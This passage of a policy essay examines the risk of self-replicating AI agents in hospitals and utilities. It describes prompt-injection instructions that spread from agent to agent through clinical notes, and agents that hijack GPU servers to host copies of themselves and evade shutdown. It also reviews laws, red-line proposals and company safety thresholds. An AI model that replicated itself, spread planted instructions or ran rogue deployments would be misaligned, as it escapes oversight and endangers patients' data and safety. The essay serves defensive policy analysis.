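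Limits on the hospital's AI help directly here because this attack can spread only through AI agents. Like a worm, it grows only if the number of agents that read each infected note, multiplied by the chance that each one follows the instruction in it, exceeds one. In a hypothetical example, four agents read each note and each has a 30% chance of following the instruction, so the result is 1.2 and the instruction spreads. If the hospital lets only two agents read each note, the result falls to 0.6 and the outbreak dies out. If it keeps four readers but switches to a model that follows the instruction 5% of the time, the result falls to 0.2.

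The hospital could also let its agents send each other only drug codes, doses and dates. A false dose could still get through, but it wouldn't carry instructions for the next agent.

As long as this outbreak stays inside the hospital, staff can end it by stopping all the agents at once, searching the records for the planted text and deleting it before restarting. They lose that control if the agents also write to agents at other hospitals, pharmacies or insurers. Self-replication is therefore a good reason for one particular limit: an agent that reads outside material shouldn't send free text to other organisations without a person's approval.

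Much of the case for this limit doesn't depend on replication. A hospital has reason to restrict what its agents may do because a single planted instruction can harm a patient. Replication makes the restriction more urgent, since one letter containing a self-replicating instruction could corrupt thousands of records. But a law against AI systems that copy themselves might not cover this attack, because it copies only the text and not the agents.

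### Hospital servers that host copies

Suppose a hospital buys a server with powerful GPUs to run an open-weight model without sending patient data to a vendor. An AI agent breaks in, installs a copy of itself and uses the GPUs at night to attack other organisations. The hospital's patients might not be harmed immediately, but the agent now controls a machine that processes their data.

The hospital's decision to use AI matters here because it would have been a much less useful host without the GPUs. Air and colleagues write that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs. This creates a conflict with security advice to run models locally, which can protect patients' privacy and help a power company meet rules that require physical control of important machines. Every local GPU server is a possible host, so a restriction that pushed operators away from vendors' models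 and towards their own could increase the number of machines available to a replicating system.

A ban on clinical AI would still leave hospitals with computers that could host a self-replicating model, because they also use GPUs for research and for displaying scans. The two smaller Qwen models that replicated in Palisade's tests each ran on a single data-centre GPU. By a measure from the research group Epoch AI, both are small enough to fit on a top consumer GPU. If capable models keep shrinking, more ordinary computers will be able to host them, including computers whose owners don't use AI.

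Some agents don't need a GPU because they use a language model that runs elsewhere. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents of this kind, such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and free software. It argues that such an agent could spread by copying only its text files, although it would then depend more on outside services. Restricting GPUs wouldn't help stop it. Blocking hospital servers from contacting AI services they don't need would work better.

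It's also unclear how much an attacker would want a hospital's server. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting a suitable GPU at $1–2 an hour, so a criminal may find it easier to rent one. Stolen hardware would matter more to an AI agent acting alone with no money.

To protect its GPU server, the hospital could allow only approved programs to run and set alarms for unusual GPU use, large file transfers and new software that serves a model. This activity should be easy to spot on a server that does the same few jobs every week.

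### The proposed red lines

Most proposals to forbid self-replication restrict what developers build. The best-known wording comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system should "be able to" copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. The rule covers making exact copies and creating new systems of similar or greater ability.

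The scientists want governments to register powerful models and large training runs. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the line on self-replication, and countries without matching rules would lose access to global markets. These measures would place no requirements on hospitals.

Read literally, the words "be able to" in the proposal would forbid all eleven systems that copied themselves in the Fudan tests, even if none ever tried to replicate without being instructed to.

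The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by a group of experts including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, lists a different version as a possible rule: AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". This forbids the behaviour but not the ability. The group doesn't endorse every rule it lists, but it thinks a good red line should be clear, forbid something obviously unacceptable and apply everywhere. Self-replication is probably obviously unacceptable when an agent is escaping shutdown, but this is less clear when an agent starts extra copies of itself to handle heavy demand. Lawmakers would have to decide whether an engineer who switched on automatic scaling months earlier had approved those copies.

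The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree on enforceable limits on AI by the end of 2026. The appeal doesn't specify those limits, but the campaign's examples include a ban on developing or deploying systems that can replicate or greatly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. A hospital that installed an open-weight model might count as deploying such a system, though the proposed ban isn't specific to hospitals or utilities.

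In the Seoul ministerial statement of May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union recognised that severe risks could come from AI that evades human oversight, including through "autonomous replication and adaptation". They agreed to work on identifying thresholds for such risks but didn't ban anything.

The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises ideas from 76 experts who met in London in December 2025 to discuss red lines for AI. Not all of the ideas had full consensus. The experts discussed self-replication as one way of losing control of AI. To prevent such a loss, they considered denying advanced models access to the hardware they run on and to large cloud and financial services. They separately considered a rule that AI may recommend actions in critical infrastructure but never carry them out without a person. Their reasons for that rule included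 hidden attacks on models and failures that cascade from one system to another, so it would make sense even if no AI system could copy itself.

The experts also saw practical problems. A capable model might get around a ban on hardware access by persuading a person to help, governments might claim exemptions for national security, and slow adoption of AI in infrastructure could be expensive.

### What the law requires

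The European Union has the most explicit rules on self-replication. The preamble to its AI Act lists models "making copies of themselves" among the risks that the most powerful general-purpose models may pose, and the Act requires providers of such models to assess and reduce these risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance, lists loss of control as one of four risks that providers must always examine, and self-replication as a possible source of it. Neither the Act nor the code forbids models that can replicate themselves, but providers must keep the risk at a level they can justify.

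California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It doesn't mention self-replication, but its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Halstead and Righetti note that both laws require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to follow them. A developer whose model escaped and spread would probably have to report it, but neither law restricts which models a hospital may run.

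The size thresholds in these laws leave a gap. The EU presumes that a model poses the most serious kind of risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's threshold is 10²⁶. A standard estimate of the calculations needed for training is:

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

One of the Qwen models in Palisade's tests has 27 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Qwen's maker reported for an earlier generation, would take about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below both thresholds. A developer could therefore release such a model without automatically triggering the strictest duties, although the EU can designate smaller models too. The experts in London warned of the same tension between rules based on computing power and models that need less of it.

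Criminal law already covers anyone who deliberately releases a worm, whether or not it uses AI. The American grid's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards also require utilities to protect their more important systems against malicious code. A special ban on replication would therefore change little for criminals or operators. It would matter mainly for developers whose agents might spread without anyone intending it.

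### Why companies dropped their thresholds

The London experts suggested that regulators hold AI companies to their own safety policies. For self-replication, this would now achieve little. Anthropic used to treat replication as a reason to strengthen its safeguards, but it has gradually removed it from its policy:

| Version of Anthropic's policy | How it treated replication |
| --- | --- |
| 1.0 (September 2023) | A trigger for stronger safeguards |
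| 2.0 (October 2024) | Part of a "checkpoint" that didn't automatically require them |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | An example of an ability that might deserve similar attention |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No longer among the thresholds |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Still not among the thresholds |

In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic expressed concern about systems that could earn money and use it to run copies of themselves in "large-scale, hard-to-shut-down operations". Its practical reason for using a checkpoint was that it expected other skills to appear before this ability. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic tested whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If it could, Anthropic would share an update, test for more dangerous abilities and aim to have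 stronger security in place or nearly in place.

To justify the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues more broadly that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. It also states that Anthropic can't yet specify in detail which tests should decide whether a model is too dangerous. Both points help explain why the company made its commitments more flexible, but not why it should drop replication in particular from the list. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI accepts that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

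One of Anthropic's four remaining thresholds could cover some cases of replication. It concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could greatly increase the chance of a global catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies and perhaps later in government and "other high-stakes settings". A model that escaped and disabled a national grid might meet it, but one that spread through a few hospitals probably wouldn't.

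OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it moved autonomous replication from the risks it tracks to a research category in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets several conditions, such as being plausible, measurable and severe. The research category is for dangers that could be severe but don't yet meet all the conditions. By May 2026, the ability to replicate no longer blocked a release, according to Air and colleagues.

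This makes some sense. A model that could spread through well-defended networks would need to be very good at hacking, which OpenAI tracks separately. But Anthropic's four thresholds don't include hacking, and the argument that replication is hard to measure is weaker now that Palisade has counted working copies in its tests.

### Whether to wait for proof

Many security specialists think self-replicating AI gets too much attention. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told AFP, in a report carried by ETV Bharat, that the biggest current threat is people who use AI to improve their attacks. An expert quoted by Live Science made a similar point and doubted that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could copy itself now, because it needs so much computing power.

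There is plenty of evidence of people misusing AI. According to WDBO (2026), Anthropic found people misusing Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, including spyware vendors and state-sponsored groups. If a hospital can afford only one new security measure this year, it should probably choose one that works against human attackers, such as patching or network separation, either of which would also slow an AI worm.

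The evidence on AI agents acting alone is more mixed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start "rogue deployments", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small ones but couldn't make them highly robust against efforts to stop them. The second finding gives sceptics some support, but METR expected it to change substantially within months. The assessment also depended on the cooperation of the companies, which could withdraw without public notice and remove some confidential details. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions.

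Supporters of early action reply that proof may come too late. If the first clear evidence of a dangerous replicator comes after it has spread, switching off the original machine won't stop the copies. Palisade director Jeffrey Ladish told The Guardian that people are "rapidly approaching the point" where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. IDAIS likewise wants tests ready before there is a meaningful chance that a system will cross its red line on self-replication.

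Recent forecasts support their concern about timing. In the survey by Halstead and Righetti, which ended in January 2026, the median expert expected AI to give many more attackers elite exploits in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Months later, Anthropic's Mythos model was so much better at developing exploits that the researchers thought both dates looked too late. They couldn't rule out that a model as capable as Mythos, released openly and without safeguards, would already be enough to do this.

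Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers years later. It did little harm by then because defenders had taken over the web addresses it contacted for instructions. An AI worm that carried its own model wouldn't need outside instructions, so defenders couldn't disable it the same way.

The risk of self-replication is a good reason to act before there is proof, but only with measures that would prevent or slow the spread. Keeping an image-reading tool out of a hospital wouldn't do either. Developers could test whether a new model can replicate before they publish its weights, because they can't take them back. During tests, they could also block agents that run commands from accessing their own weights and the open internet. Hospitals and utilities that run models on their own GPUs could limit which machines can reach those servers and which outside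 services the servers can contact. These precautions are far less disruptive than giving up the tools, and most of them would also protect against human attackers.
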